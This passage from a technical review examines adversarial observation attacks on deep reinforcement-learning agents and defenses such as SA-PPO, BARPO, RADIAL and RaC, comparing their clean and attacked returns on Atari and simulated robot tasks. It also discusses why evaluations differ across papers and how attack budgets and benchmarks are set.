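Larger budgets make it harder for a policy to be both optimal and robust. On RoadRunner, Li and colleagues trained CAR-DQN and RADIAL at three budgets and attacked each agent at all three. The table again shows the lower of the two attack results.

| Agent and training budget | Nominal | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 3/255 | Attacked at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
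| CAR-DQN, 1/255 | 49,398 | 47,526 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
| RADIAL, 1/255 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,036 | 23,248 |
| CAR-DQN, 3/255 | 47,348 | 46,284 | 42,602 | 24,862 |
| RADIAL, 3/255 | 34,656 | 35,094 | 34,374 | 27,926 |
| CAR-DQN, 5/255 | 42,545 | 43,230 | 37,535 | 38,150 |
| RADIAL, 5/255 | 35,160 | 36,158 | 36,732 | 34,592 |

CAR-DQN trained at 1/255 lost two thirds of its return at 5/255, and RADIAL held up better beyond its training budget. When CAR-DQN trained at 5/255, it kept 38,150 points at that budget, so a high return is possible there. Training at 5/255 instead of 1/255 lowered CAR-DQN's nominal return by 14% and RADIAL's by 24%. If the consistency assumption holds at 5/255, a perfectly trained agent would lose nothing. A change of five brightness levels barely alters what a screen shows, so the loss more likely comes from training becoming harder as the budget grows than from a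 failure of the assumption.

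## How much clean return adversarial training costs

The alignment theorem of 2024 implies that a perfectly trained agent can be robust without losing any clean return, provided that false readings never change the best action. Real training is imperfect, and the loss can be large. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured how much clean return simulated robots lose when trained only against an adversary. They attribute the loss to the way training searches for a policy.

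### Max-min training on four robots

The experiment compared ordinary PPO with a version that optimizes only the max-min objective. Both collect undisturbed episodes and estimate the advantage of each recorded action. The max-min version then runs PGD on every recorded state to find the false reading at which PPO's objective is lowest. At that reading, the agent is least likely to repeat a good action or most likely to repeat a bad one. The max-min version trains the policy only on these false readings.

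Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method. For each method, they picked the median agent based on nominal return and returns under random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, then also attacked it with SA-RL and PA-AD. The table gives each median agent's nominal return, followed by its lowest return under the six attacks.

| Task (budget) | Ordinary PPO | Max-min training | Loss of nominal return |
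|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 32% |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 55% |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 72% |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 68% |

The paper reports 56% for Walker2d, but the returns it lists give 55%. Max-min training raised the attacked return on all four tasks. The Ant agent kept 96% of its nominal return under attack, though that return was so low that there was little for an attack to reduce. On Humanoid, where Li and colleagues ran only the first four attacks, max-min training reduced both the nominal return, from 5,227 with ordinary PPO to 551, and the lowest attacked return, from 910 to 522.

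The agents that trained on attacked episodes in 2020 probably collapsed because they fell over before they could collect useful data. Here no attack disturbed the episodes, so the loss must have another cause. One clue is that the Hopper agent's return rose from 2,101 to 3,156 when the critic attack falsified its observations. Small changes to the observations made the same network hop much better, so it performed well below its ability when the observations were true.

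### How an adversary can block the way to the best policy

If false readings never change the best action, ordinary and max-min training have the same best policy. But both follow gradients, so they can stop at any policy that no small change would improve, which Li and colleagues call a first-order stationary policy. They proved that max-min training approaches such policies about as fast as ordinary training does, under smoothness assumptions that they concede may not hold for deep networks. The theorem doesn't establish how good the resulting policy is.

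They argue that the strongest adversary adds many stopping points with low returns. Their example has two states and two actions, A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.45 | 30% |
| 1 | B | −0.10 | 1% |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 80% |
| 2 | B | 0.50 | 1% |

The agent receives a reward in state 2 and a penalty in state 1. The best policy is to play A in both states, which incurs a penalty to reach state 2 but then tends to keep the agent there. Its value, averaged over the two starting states, is 1.03. The adversary may report either state as the other, but this doesn't harm the best policy because A is the best action in both.

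Suppose the agent starts by playing B in every state, for an average value of −0.65. Ordinary training can improve it in two stages. The agent first learns to play A in state 2, which keeps it there longer and raises its average value to 0.23. Giving up some reward to leave state 1 is then worthwhile, so the agent learns to play A there too, which raises the average to 1.03.

The adversary blocks the first stage by swapping the readings if the agent plays A only when it reads state 2. The agent then takes a penalty for leaving state 1 and leaves state 2 at once, which gives −2.09, the lowest value of any policy. The agent could avoid this by learning A equally fast in both states, but its value would first fall, to about −0.94 when it plays A 35% of the time, and would return to −0.65 only at about 63%. Every small change to the starting policy therefore lowers the worst-case return, so max-min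 training stays at that policy. In a simple problem of this kind, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies ended at the low point.

The best policy is harder to find because the only policies near it that lose nothing to the adversary are those that play A equally often in both states. These policies form a single line leading to the best policy, and the adversary can exploit any nearby policy off that line.

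The example proves that this can happen, but not that it happened to the robots. The consistency assumption fails almost everywhere for robots with continuous forces, so the two objectives may have different optima. The adversary in the robot experiments was also weaker than the one in the theory, because it evaluated each step using advantages from undisturbed episodes. Li and colleagues show training curves for the robots but not gradient sizes, which would indicate whether the max-min agents had reached stationary policies or were still learning slowly.

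### Training against a less harmful adversary

Their remedy, BARPO, keeps an adversary but gives it a different goal. It has two levels, hence the "bilevel" in its full name, Bilevel Adversarially Robust Policy Optimization. The inner level picks the false reading that changes the agent's action probabilities most:

$$\nu(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

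The outer level trains the agent to earn a high return when it sees the false reading $\nu(s)$. The adversary looks for large changes in behavior, harmful or not, so it lowers the agent's value less than the strongest adversary would. If false readings never change the best action, the best policy stays the same.

In the two-state example, this adversary swaps the readings whenever the agent treats them differently. An agent can learn under a constant swap as easily as without one. It first learns to play A on the reading that now means state 2, then on the other reading too. It ends at the best policy, but its nominal return is very poor on the way.

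Li and colleagues also proved that, for small changes in behavior, an attack that lowers the agent's value by gradient descent does damage at least proportional to the KL divergence it causes, and they use this to justify the new goal. But the theorem assumes a reading that is already harmful, while BARPO starts from a reading that changes the agent's behavior, so it doesn't show that BARPO's readings are harmful. MAD, which uses the same search as BARPO, is often a weak attack.

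The full method adds the ordinary PPO loss on true readings, which the paper calls guidance. A weight $\kappa$ sets how much the adversarial loss counts relative to the PPO loss. The table shows what each part contributes, again listing nominal return and then the lowest return under the six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 2,101 → 1,001 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 1,709 → 1,648 |
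| Max-min with guidance | 3,699 → 1,130 | 4,206 → 2,496 | 4,997 → 1,086 | 5,390 → 1,185 |
| BARPO without guidance | 3,675 → 1,037 | 4,287 → 3,473 | 3,619 → 3,337 | 3,647 → 2,659 |
| BARPO with guidance | 3,684 → 1,340 | 4,732 → 2,699 | 4,837 → 3,181 | 5,024 → 2,825 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 → 1,286 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,367 → 2,355 |

Both unguided methods, max-min training and BARPO, train on false readings. They differ in how they choose the false reading and in the search they use, which is PGD for max-min training and SGLD for BARPO. Switching from max-min training to BARPO raised nominal return by 75% on Hopper and by more than 100% on the other three tasks, and it raised return under attack on all four. Robustness therefore did not require most of the loss in return under max-min training.

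With guidance, max-min training came within about 1% of ordinary PPO's nominal return on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its attacked return barely changed on HalfCheetah (from 1,079 to 1,086) and fell on Ant (from 1,648 to 1,185). Guided BARPO's nominal return was 3% lower than guided max-min training's on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant, but its attacked return was more than twice as high on both.

SA-PPO and BARPO use the same search, but SA-PPO penalizes the change in behavior the search finds, while BARPO trains the agent to act well at the reading that causes it. BARPO's paper also tests a "minimax" variant of its KL search, and the results are identical to SA-PPO's. BARPO's return under attack was higher than SA-PPO's by about 1,700 points on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, 470 on Ant, and 54 on Hopper. These scores come from BARPO's developers, and BARPO was not among the defenses tested against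 2,328 attackers each in September 2026.

Raising the weight $\kappa$ trades nominal return for attacked return, on worse terms as $\kappa$ grows. On HalfCheetah, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered BARPO's nominal return from 5,133 to 4,837 and raised its attacked return from 749 to 3,181. A further increase to 1.0 lowered nominal return by another 994 points and raised attacked return by only 255. On Ant, going from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered nominal return by 572 points and raised attacked return by 2,386. On Hopper, a weight of 0.1 gave lower nominal and attacked returns than either larger weight, so raising it from 0.1 involved no tradeoff.

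### Defenses that raise nominal return

The losses under pure max-min training are not typical of the defenses that researchers use. Li and colleagues also trained 17 agents with each of two defenses, RADIAL and WocaR-RL. Compared with ordinary PPO, nominal return changed as follows:

| Defense | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | +14% | +5% | −5% | 0% |
| RADIAL | +6% | −46% | −6% | −19% |
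| WocaR-RL | +18% | −9% | −6% | −24% |
| BARPO | +20% | +2% | −4% | −7% |

Each percentage compares one median agent with another, so small differences mean little. RADIAL's loss on Walker2d is probably real, because its nominal return there was also the lowest of the six defenses in the Advis evaluation. All four defenses gained on Hopper. The ordinary agent's return there varied by 638 points between episodes, compared with 20 for BARPO and 35 for WocaR-RL, so much of the gain for those two may come from falling less often.

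Humanoid shows the clearest gain. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported a nominal return of 5,271 for PPO and 6,624 for SA-PPO, an increase of 26%. They suggested that on a task that is hard to learn, a robust objective can help even without an adversary. Li and colleagues trained new agents and found a similar gain, with returns of 5,227 for PPO, 6,315 for SA-PPO and 6,615 for BARPO. Even max-min training reached 6,035 once it had guidance.

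One possible explanation is that the smoothness penalty acts as regularization. It stops the network from reacting to tiny differences between states, which may help it generalize from limited data. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Shen and colleagues in which smoothing improved both nominal return and robustness for two other learning algorithms. Regularization may well help on Humanoid, but the number of observation coordinates does not predict where it will help. SA-PPO gained 14% on Hopper, which has 11 coordinates, and nothing on Ant, which has 111.

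Another explanation, which fits the 2020 DDPG results well, is that the ordinary agents were poor. With convex relaxation, the smoothness penalty raised nominal return from 1,487 to 2,254 on Ant and from 1,870 to 4,540 on Walker2d. On those tasks, the undefended DDPG agents had less than half the return of ordinary PPO in the 2026 experiments, so they had plenty of room to improve. On Hopper, where undefended DDPG did well, the penalty lowered nominal return from 3,302 to 3,128. Zhang and colleagues also chose these agents by their attacked return, so their nominal returns may not be typical.

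A poor baseline is a less convincing explanation for SA-PPO's lead on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues took the best PPO settings from a published search and reused them for SA-PPO, adjusting only the penalty weight. Bad luck explains part of the gap. The PPO agent's return varied by 1,074 points between episodes, and it was higher under random noise (5,648) than without any disturbance. If 5,648 is closer to PPO's usual performance, SA-PPO's lead shrinks from about 1,350 points to just under 1,000. Longer training or different settings might narrow it further. The choice of baseline can change how much clean return any defense appears to lose or gain.

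*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* reports a gain even without perturbations. Smoothness is an unlikely cause, because the adversary interferes with actions, not observations. The disturbed actions take the agent to states it would otherwise rarely visit, which may help it learn.

### Scaling the attack to what a state can bear

BARPO weakens the adversary in the same way in every state, but some states leave less room for error than others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge, where a badly wrong reading sends the agent over the edge, although it could recover from the same error on open ground. If the agent has to cross the bridge, no amount of training will teach it to do so safely under that attack.

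The proposed solution limits the damage in each state. Let $Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)$ be the best achievable return after an action without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best achievable return under the strongest attack. An attack $\xi$ is reward-preserving at level $\alpha$ if an agent that has adapted to it can still earn

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

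If the two returns are 100 and 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 68 under the attack. At $\alpha=1$ the attack can do no damage, and at $\alpha=0$ only the ordinary budget limits it.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of nominal and worst-case return, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. When the attack uses its full allowance, an agent should switch to a safer action if the gain in worst-case return exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in nominal return. At $\alpha=0.5$, the two returns count equally. At $\alpha=0.6$, the agent should give up a point of nominal return only for more than 1.5 points of worst-case return. A developer can therefore set this trade-off directly through $\alpha$, but has to find the effect of a penalty weight by experiment.

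In a gridworld with a large set of possible disturbances, an agent that maximized worst-case return avoided the path to the goal, but with $\alpha=0.3$ the agent reached the goal.

For larger problems, a neural network estimates the agent's return under an attack of a given strength. Before each step, the program tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that meets the limit. It then draws the attack's strength at random so that about 99% of draws fall below that largest strength. The occasional stronger attack gives the network data on the full range of strengths. The limit holds only approximately because the best achievable returns are unknown, and the program uses the returns of a slightly older copy of the agent instead.

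The HalfCheetah agent first trained for 20 million steps with SAC, another standard learning algorithm, then for 30 million more under a gradient attack guided by the agent's own value estimates. The attack budget limited the perturbation's overall length rather than the change to each coordinate. Agents trained at one constant strength did well mainly at that strength, while agents trained at random strengths did reasonably well across the range. The best reward-preserving agent, at $\alpha=0.6$, earned more than the agents trained at random strengths, both at every attack strength and without an attack. In tests with other attacks, some specialized agents slightly outperformed it at particular strengths.

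These results cover one task with three training runs per setting, and the only attacks tested were gradient attacks and random noise. Learned adversaries such as SA-RL or PA-AD, which were not tested, might exploit weaknesses that gradient attacks don't target during training, as they did with earlier attack-driven defenses.

### Setting a limit on the loss under attack

The RaC methods of Andam and colleagues approach the exchange rate from the other side, by limiting the loss instead of the attack. With $\eta$ as the tolerance, they solve

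$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le \eta\,|J(\pi)|$$

A standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. After each batch of episodes, the program compares an estimated gap $C$ with the permitted loss and updates

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\nu\,(C-\eta\,|J(\pi)|)\}$$

where $\nu$ is a step size. The weight grows while the estimated loss is too large and shrinks once it falls within the limit. An ordinary robustness penalty is the special case in which $\lambda$ never changes.

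Nobody can compute the true gap, so RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use upper bounds on it, with constants estimated from observed rewards and advantages. They also rescale the penalty's gradient to the size of the reward's gradient, so that $\lambda$ alone sets the balance between the two in the policy update. This rescaling accounts for most of the extra training time, which is about 19 minutes for RaC-SA on top of SA-PPO's 2.2 hours.

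Andam and colleagues tried three tolerances under the Robust Sarsa attack. The table gives the attacked returns.

| Task and method | 10% tolerance | 20% tolerance | 50% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
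| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

A stricter tolerance is meant to reduce the loss under attack, usually with some drop in nominal return. Walker2d is the only environment where attacked return fell steadily as the tolerance rose. On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA did best with the loosest setting. A tolerance of 20% was the most consistent choice. Andam and colleagues don't give nominal returns for each tolerance, so it is unknown how much a stricter one lowers them.

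The tolerance is also a poor predictor of how much the agent loses. The next table compares the tolerance used for each main result with the loss under the most damaging of the 2,328 attackers.

| Task and method | Tolerance | Nominal → attacked | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 50% | 4,983 → 4,802 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 20% | 5,903 → 3,728 | 37% |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 20% | 2,276 → 1,074 | 53% |
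| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 20% | 2,617 → 1,487 | 43% |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 10% | 5,763 → 3,866 | 33% |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 10% | 5,585 → 4,644 | 17% |

Five of the six agents lost more return than their tolerance allowed. Part of the mismatch arises because the constraint applies to discounted return, while the experiments report undiscounted totals. Andam and colleagues also omit some terms of the bounds to keep training stable, and they prove how far the loss can exceed the limit because of this omission alone.

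The looseness of the bound is a larger problem. At a tolerance of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, RaC-SA's constraint requires an average total variation distance of at most 0.0005. By the KL estimate that the training code uses, a false reading could shift one coordinate of the mean action by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation. Even a 50% tolerance would allow only five times as much. Apart from the difference in discounting, an agent that lost more than its tolerance under attack must have violated the true constraint, and therefore also the much stricter estimated one. While the estimate stays above the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising at any tolerance, so the choice of tolerance mostly affects how fast the penalty grows. This may be why the results follow no clear order.

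The evaluation has no undefended agent, but it does show how adding the SA-Reg penalty to another defense changes nominal return. WocaR-RL's nominal return fell by 16% on HalfCheetah, 5% on Hopper and 25% on Walker2d. RADIAL's fell by 17% on Hopper but rose by 30% on HalfCheetah and 47% on Walker2d. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL lost about 1,600 points of nominal return but gained about 4,260 under attack, while RADIAL's return rose both with and without an attack.

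## Why the same defense scores differently from paper to paper

Four papers report results for SA-PPO, the defense that adds a smoothness penalty to PPO, on the same simulated robots at the same attack budgets. For each evaluation, the table gives the agent's return without an attack, followed by its lowest return under the attacks tried.

| Evaluation | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) |
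|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, SGLD | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 3,518 → 1,286 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,780 → 1,443 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 | 4,903 → 3,796 |

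Returns under attack on Hopper are all within 330 points of each other, but on Walker2d the highest is seven times the lowest. No paper's evaluation was consistently stricter than the others', because Andam and colleagues report the lowest return on Walker2d and the highest on HalfCheetah.

### What the four papers did differently

All four papers used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and trained SA-PPO for 2 million steps on these three robots. Network size and training length therefore can't explain the gaps, but the tests differed in other ways.

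| | Zhang, 2020 | Zhang, 2021 | Li, 2026 | Andam, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks | Robust Sarsa, alone and with MAD | Robust Sarsa, SA-RL | Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD | Robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD |
| Training runs | at least 15 | 21 | 17 | 3 per setting |
| Agent reported | one per solver | median | median | most robust setting |
| Episodes per attack | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Average | mean | mean | mean | interquartile mean |

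The simulator version also changed. Andam and colleagues used version 5 of the robot tasks, while the older code ran on version 2, which nobody maintains anymore. Li and colleagues describe a Humanoid with 348 observation coordinates, while the 2020 version had 376, so they probably used a newer release too, at least for that task.

### Tracing the gaps on Walker2d

SA-PPO's score fell from 2,908 in 2021 to 997 in 2026 mostly because the later test included a stronger attack, PA-AD, which did not exist when the 2021 paper appeared. In the 2026 test, Li and colleagues' SA-PPO agent scored 2,775 under Robust Sarsa and 3,356 under SA-RL, but 997 under PA-AD. Without PA-AD, the two papers' results would have differed by 133 points. Sun and colleagues had earlier tested SA-PPO with PA-AD and got a similar score, 1,042.

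The agent's lowest return under attack rose from 2,076 in the 2020 paper to 2,908 in the 2021 paper. Attack strength can't explain the rise, because the later paper ran Robust Sarsa with the same 30 settings and added SA-RL, and an extra attack can't raise an agent's minimum. Under Robust Sarsa alone, the return rose from 2,168 to 3,808. Both papers report a nominal return of 4,487 with a standard deviation of 61, which suggests that they tested the same agent, but the return under random noise was 4,475 in 2020 and 4,867 in 2021. Zhang and colleagues may have carried the nominal return over from the earlier paper and measured the attacked returns on a newly trained agent.

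Andam and colleagues' figure of 401 is low largely because they report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the few episodes that went well. Suppose every episode under the most damaging attacker ended either in a fall that scored 401 or in a normal walk that scored 6,129. Given how much the returns varied, about one episode in six would have been a normal walk, and the ordinary mean would be about 1,300, which is higher than the 997 that Li and colleagues found.

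The number of episodes matters less. The 2021 test had 50 episodes and a standard deviation of 1,136, which gives an average a standard error of about 160 points. Picking the lowest of 150 such averages would understate the score by roughly 400 points even if all 150 attackers were equally strong. That bias is noticeable but much smaller than the largest gaps on Walker2d.

Andam and colleagues' agents also walked better without an attack. Four of their six defenses had nominal returns above 5,700 on Walker2d, while no agent in the other three papers exceeded 4,912. The newer simulator may give higher returns, or the wider search over learning rates may have produced better agents. Both changed at once, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

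### Tracing the gaps on HalfCheetah

Andam and colleagues' agent kept the most return on HalfCheetah, despite the 2,328 attackers trained against it. More attackers cannot make an agent look more robust, so the agents or the simulators must have differed between papers.

The choice of average doesn't explain this gap. Under the most damaging attack, the returns of Andam and colleagues' agent had a standard deviation of only 92 points, so the ordinary mean must be close to the interquartile mean.

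A more likely cause is how each paper selected the agent it reported. Li and colleagues reported the median of 17 agents, and even without an attack, that agent's return had a standard deviation of 1,456 points between episodes. Andam and colleagues reported the agent that did best against the attackers, which will usually score higher than a median one. Its return without an attack had a standard deviation of only 36 points.

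Andam and colleagues also searched over learning rates and rewrote the training code, correcting an error in one of its solvers. To separate these causes, someone would have to change one at a time, or run the same attacks on saved agents from all four papers. The second test is hard because the older saved agents load only in their original code and depend on the old simulator. Andam and colleagues' library saves agents in a portable form, together with their settings and the result of every test episode.

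### The cost depends on the baseline

How much a defense reduces an agent's return without an attack is measured against an undefended agent, so the result depends on that agent's return too. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared an SA-PPO agent that scored 3,632 on HalfCheetah with a PPO agent that scored 7,117, a loss of 49%. In 2026, Li and colleagues compared an SA-PPO agent that scored 4,780 with a PPO agent that scored 5,048, a loss of 5%.

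The gap between the defended and undefended agents was 3,217 points smaller in the 2026 paper than in the 2021 paper, because the undefended agent scored 2,069 points lower and the SA-PPO agent scored 1,148 points higher. The 2026 SA-PPO agent scored 5% below the undefended agent from the same paper, but 33% below the one from 2021. The 5% loss is within the noise, because the difference of 268 points has a standard error of about 220.

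The next table shows how SA-PPO's nominal return compared with that of ordinary PPO in the three papers that trained both.

| Task | 2020, SGLD | 2020, convex relaxation | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +11% | +17% | +17% | +14% |
| Walker2d | +6% | −3% | 0% | +5% |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | −49% | −5% |
| Ant | – | – | −25% | 0% |

The papers agree fairly well on Hopper and Walker2d but disagree on HalfCheetah and Ant. Zhang and colleagues took their PPO settings for Hopper and Walker2d from a published search, but ran their own grid search over PPO's learning rates and exploration bonus for HalfCheetah and Ant. They reused those settings for SA-PPO and tuned only its penalty weight, choosing the weight whose median agent had the highest return under attack.

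This procedure can overstate how much the defense reduces nominal return. The defended agent has to use learning rates that suit the undefended agent, and its penalty weight is chosen for robustness alone. A different learning rate or a smaller penalty might have preserved more nominal return. The 49% is therefore the drop from adding the penalty to a well-tuned PPO agent without retuning its other settings. To find the smallest possible drop, a developer would have to tune both agents equally thoroughly and report the nominal return at several penalty weights.

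Measures that divide by nominal return have a similar problem, so they are useful only alongside the nominal and attacked returns. On HalfCheetah, the 2021 SA-PPO agent kept 83% of its nominal return under attack and Andam and colleagues' agent kept 77%, but the 2021 agent earned 768 points less under attack. Li and colleagues' own robustness score is the relative change from nominal to attacked return. Pure max-min training scores better than BARPO on HalfCheetah by this measure (−0.24 against −0.34), although BARPO earned about three times as much under attack.

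### What epsilon leaves out

The attack budgets match across the four papers, but the same number can stand for different physical errors. In the robot tasks, the budget applies to normalized observations. The program subtracts a running mean $m_i$ from each coordinate $s_i$ and divides by a running standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A limit of $\epsilon$ on the normalized reading is therefore a limit of $\epsilon\sigma_i$ on the real one:

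$$\tilde s_i=\frac{s_i-m_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad |\tilde s_i'-\tilde s_i|\le\epsilon\iff|s_i'-s_i|\le\epsilon\,\sigma_i$$

A budget of 0.15 lets the attacker misreport a joint's speed by up to 0.6 radians per second if that speed has a standard deviation of 4, but by only 0.3 if the standard deviation is 2. The budget also allows much larger errors in coordinates that vary widely than in those that barely change.

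The standard deviations come from the agent's own experience, so they can differ even between two agents in the same paper. A robot that runs fast has a wider range of speeds than one that shuffles, so at the same $\epsilon$ an attacker can misreport the fast robot's speed by more. A defense that slows the agent may therefore reduce the physical size of the attack against it. None of the four comparisons corrects for this.

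How much this matters depends on the task. Andam and colleagues attacked SA-PPO with Robust Sarsa at several budgets. On HalfCheetah, raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered the attacked return only from 3,941 to 3,796. On Walker2d, the return fell from 803 at a budget of 0.05 to 410 at 0.075 and 107 at 0.1. If the standard deviations in one Walker2d experiment were 1.5 times those in another, a budget of 0.05 in the first would allow the same physical errors as 0.075 in the second, enough to roughly halve SA-PPO's return. Andam and colleagues' Walker2d agents had unusually high nominal returns, which suggests they walked faster, so larger physical errors could explain part of the drop to 401.

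The next table collects the budgets that researchers have used for the same tasks.

| Task | Budgets |
|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 in all four papers, also 0.05 and 0.1 in 2026 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 in all four papers, also 0.075 and 0.1 in 2026 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 in three papers, also 0.05 and 0.075 in 2026 |
| Ant | 0.15 with PPO, 0.2 with DDPG |
| Humanoid | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.15 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.3 |
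| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 1.5 |
| Atari games | 0.0002 to 0.001 in attack papers, 1/255 to 5/255 in defense papers |

These numbers correspond to very different attacks. The attacker can shift each reading by 0.05 standard deviations on Walker2d and by 1.5 on Reacher. Few engineers would accept a sensor with errors as large as those on Reacher, so the Reacher result concerns a much cruder form of interference.

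Most later papers reused the early values. Andam and colleagues, for example, chose the budgets "commonly used in prior work". This makes the scores easier to compare but doesn't connect them to any real sensor. An engineer who wants to know whether a defense would cope with a gyroscope of known accuracy needs the standard deviation of each coordinate to convert the budget into physical units. Andam and colleagues' library stores these values with every agent, so the conversion is simple for agents trained with it.

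Budgets for Atari games are easier to compare because pixel brightness has the same fixed scale for every agent. They still vary widely, since a budget of 1/255 is about 20 times the smallest in the table.

### Attempts at a common benchmark

A shared benchmark could standardize the simulator, the attacks and the reporting rules. *RRLS*, which Zouitine and colleagues introduced in 2024, focuses on shifts in the environment, such as changes to a robot's physical properties. SA-PPO was designed for a different threat model, false observations, so a good score on *RRLS* would not show whether it withstands them.

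*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of disturbances. The benchmark has more than 60 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands, tasks with safety limits and tasks for several cooperating agents. Of its three "disruptors", one alters the state and reward that the agent observes, one alters the agent's action before the environment carries it out, and one alters the environment itself. Disruptors can act at every step, once per episode or at other intervals, and users can combine them, though not every task supports every type.

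The disruptors work in four modes. A random disturbance adds Gaussian or uniform noise. An adversarial disturbance is a harmful change chosen within set limits. An internal shift changes the robot, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5. An external disturbance changes the robot's surroundings, such as the wind or the position of an object. Gu and colleagues tested standard, robust, safety-constrained and multi-agent algorithms and found that current methods often did poorly on difficult tasks even when only one part of the loop was disrupted.

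Robust Gymnasium accepts any algorithm as the adversary, so a tester could connect SA-RL or a similar attacker, but the adversary Gu and colleagues feature is a large language model. The model receives a task description and the current state and reward, then outputs a false state. Unlike SA-RL and PA-AD, it doesn't train against the agent over many episodes, so it may miss weaknesses that a trained attacker would find. The benchmark's stated objective is the expected return under a given disturbance, not the lowest return across attackers. Users also choose the type, strength and timing of each disturbance, so two papers that both use Robust Gymnasium could report figures that aren't comparable.

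### A fixed grid of attacks and filters

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) fixed more of the test conditions. They trained one DQN, one PPO and one SAC agent on each of two tasks. In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft using eight observed values, and in highway-v0 it drives in traffic using 25 values describing the vehicles' motion. Each of the six agents faced FGSM, PGD, JSMA or no attack. JSMA changes only the few observed values that most influence the agent's output, by default two per iteration.

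The defenses are filters applied to each observation before the agent receives it, so none of them requires retraining. Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations. Feature squeezing rounds each value to one of 16 levels. A detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean. With other filters and an undefended condition, the grid has 192 combinations. Mohan and colleagues ran each at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed, for 115,200 episodes in total.

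They summarize each combination by the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area for the undefended agent without an attack. If $R(\epsilon)$ is the return at budget $\epsilon$ and $R_0$ the undisturbed return, the score is

$$\frac{1}{0.05\,R_0}\int_0^{0.05}R(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

A score of 1 means no overall loss. The table gives some of the results.

| Agent and attack | No defense | Temporal smoothing | Feature squeezing | Detector |
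|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.170 |
| Highway, PPO, PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Several filters did more harm than the attacks. The detector gave the LunarLander DQN agent almost the same score under all three attacks, between −2.018 and −2.027, so nearly all the damage came from the detector. Temporal smoothing recovered about 40% of the score that the LunarLander SAC agent lost under PGD. But it nearly halved the score of the highway SAC agent, which the attacks had not harmed, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong.

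A score that averages return across attack budgets can hide complete failure at the largest budget. Suppose an agent keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05. Joining the measured points with straight lines and averaging from 0 to 0.05 still gives a score of 0.75.

The score also depends on the baseline return it is divided by, and a small baseline exaggerates every change. The LunarLander PPO agent, which was weak to begin with, scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack with no defense, and about −16.6 with one of the filters. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading the high scores as robustness.

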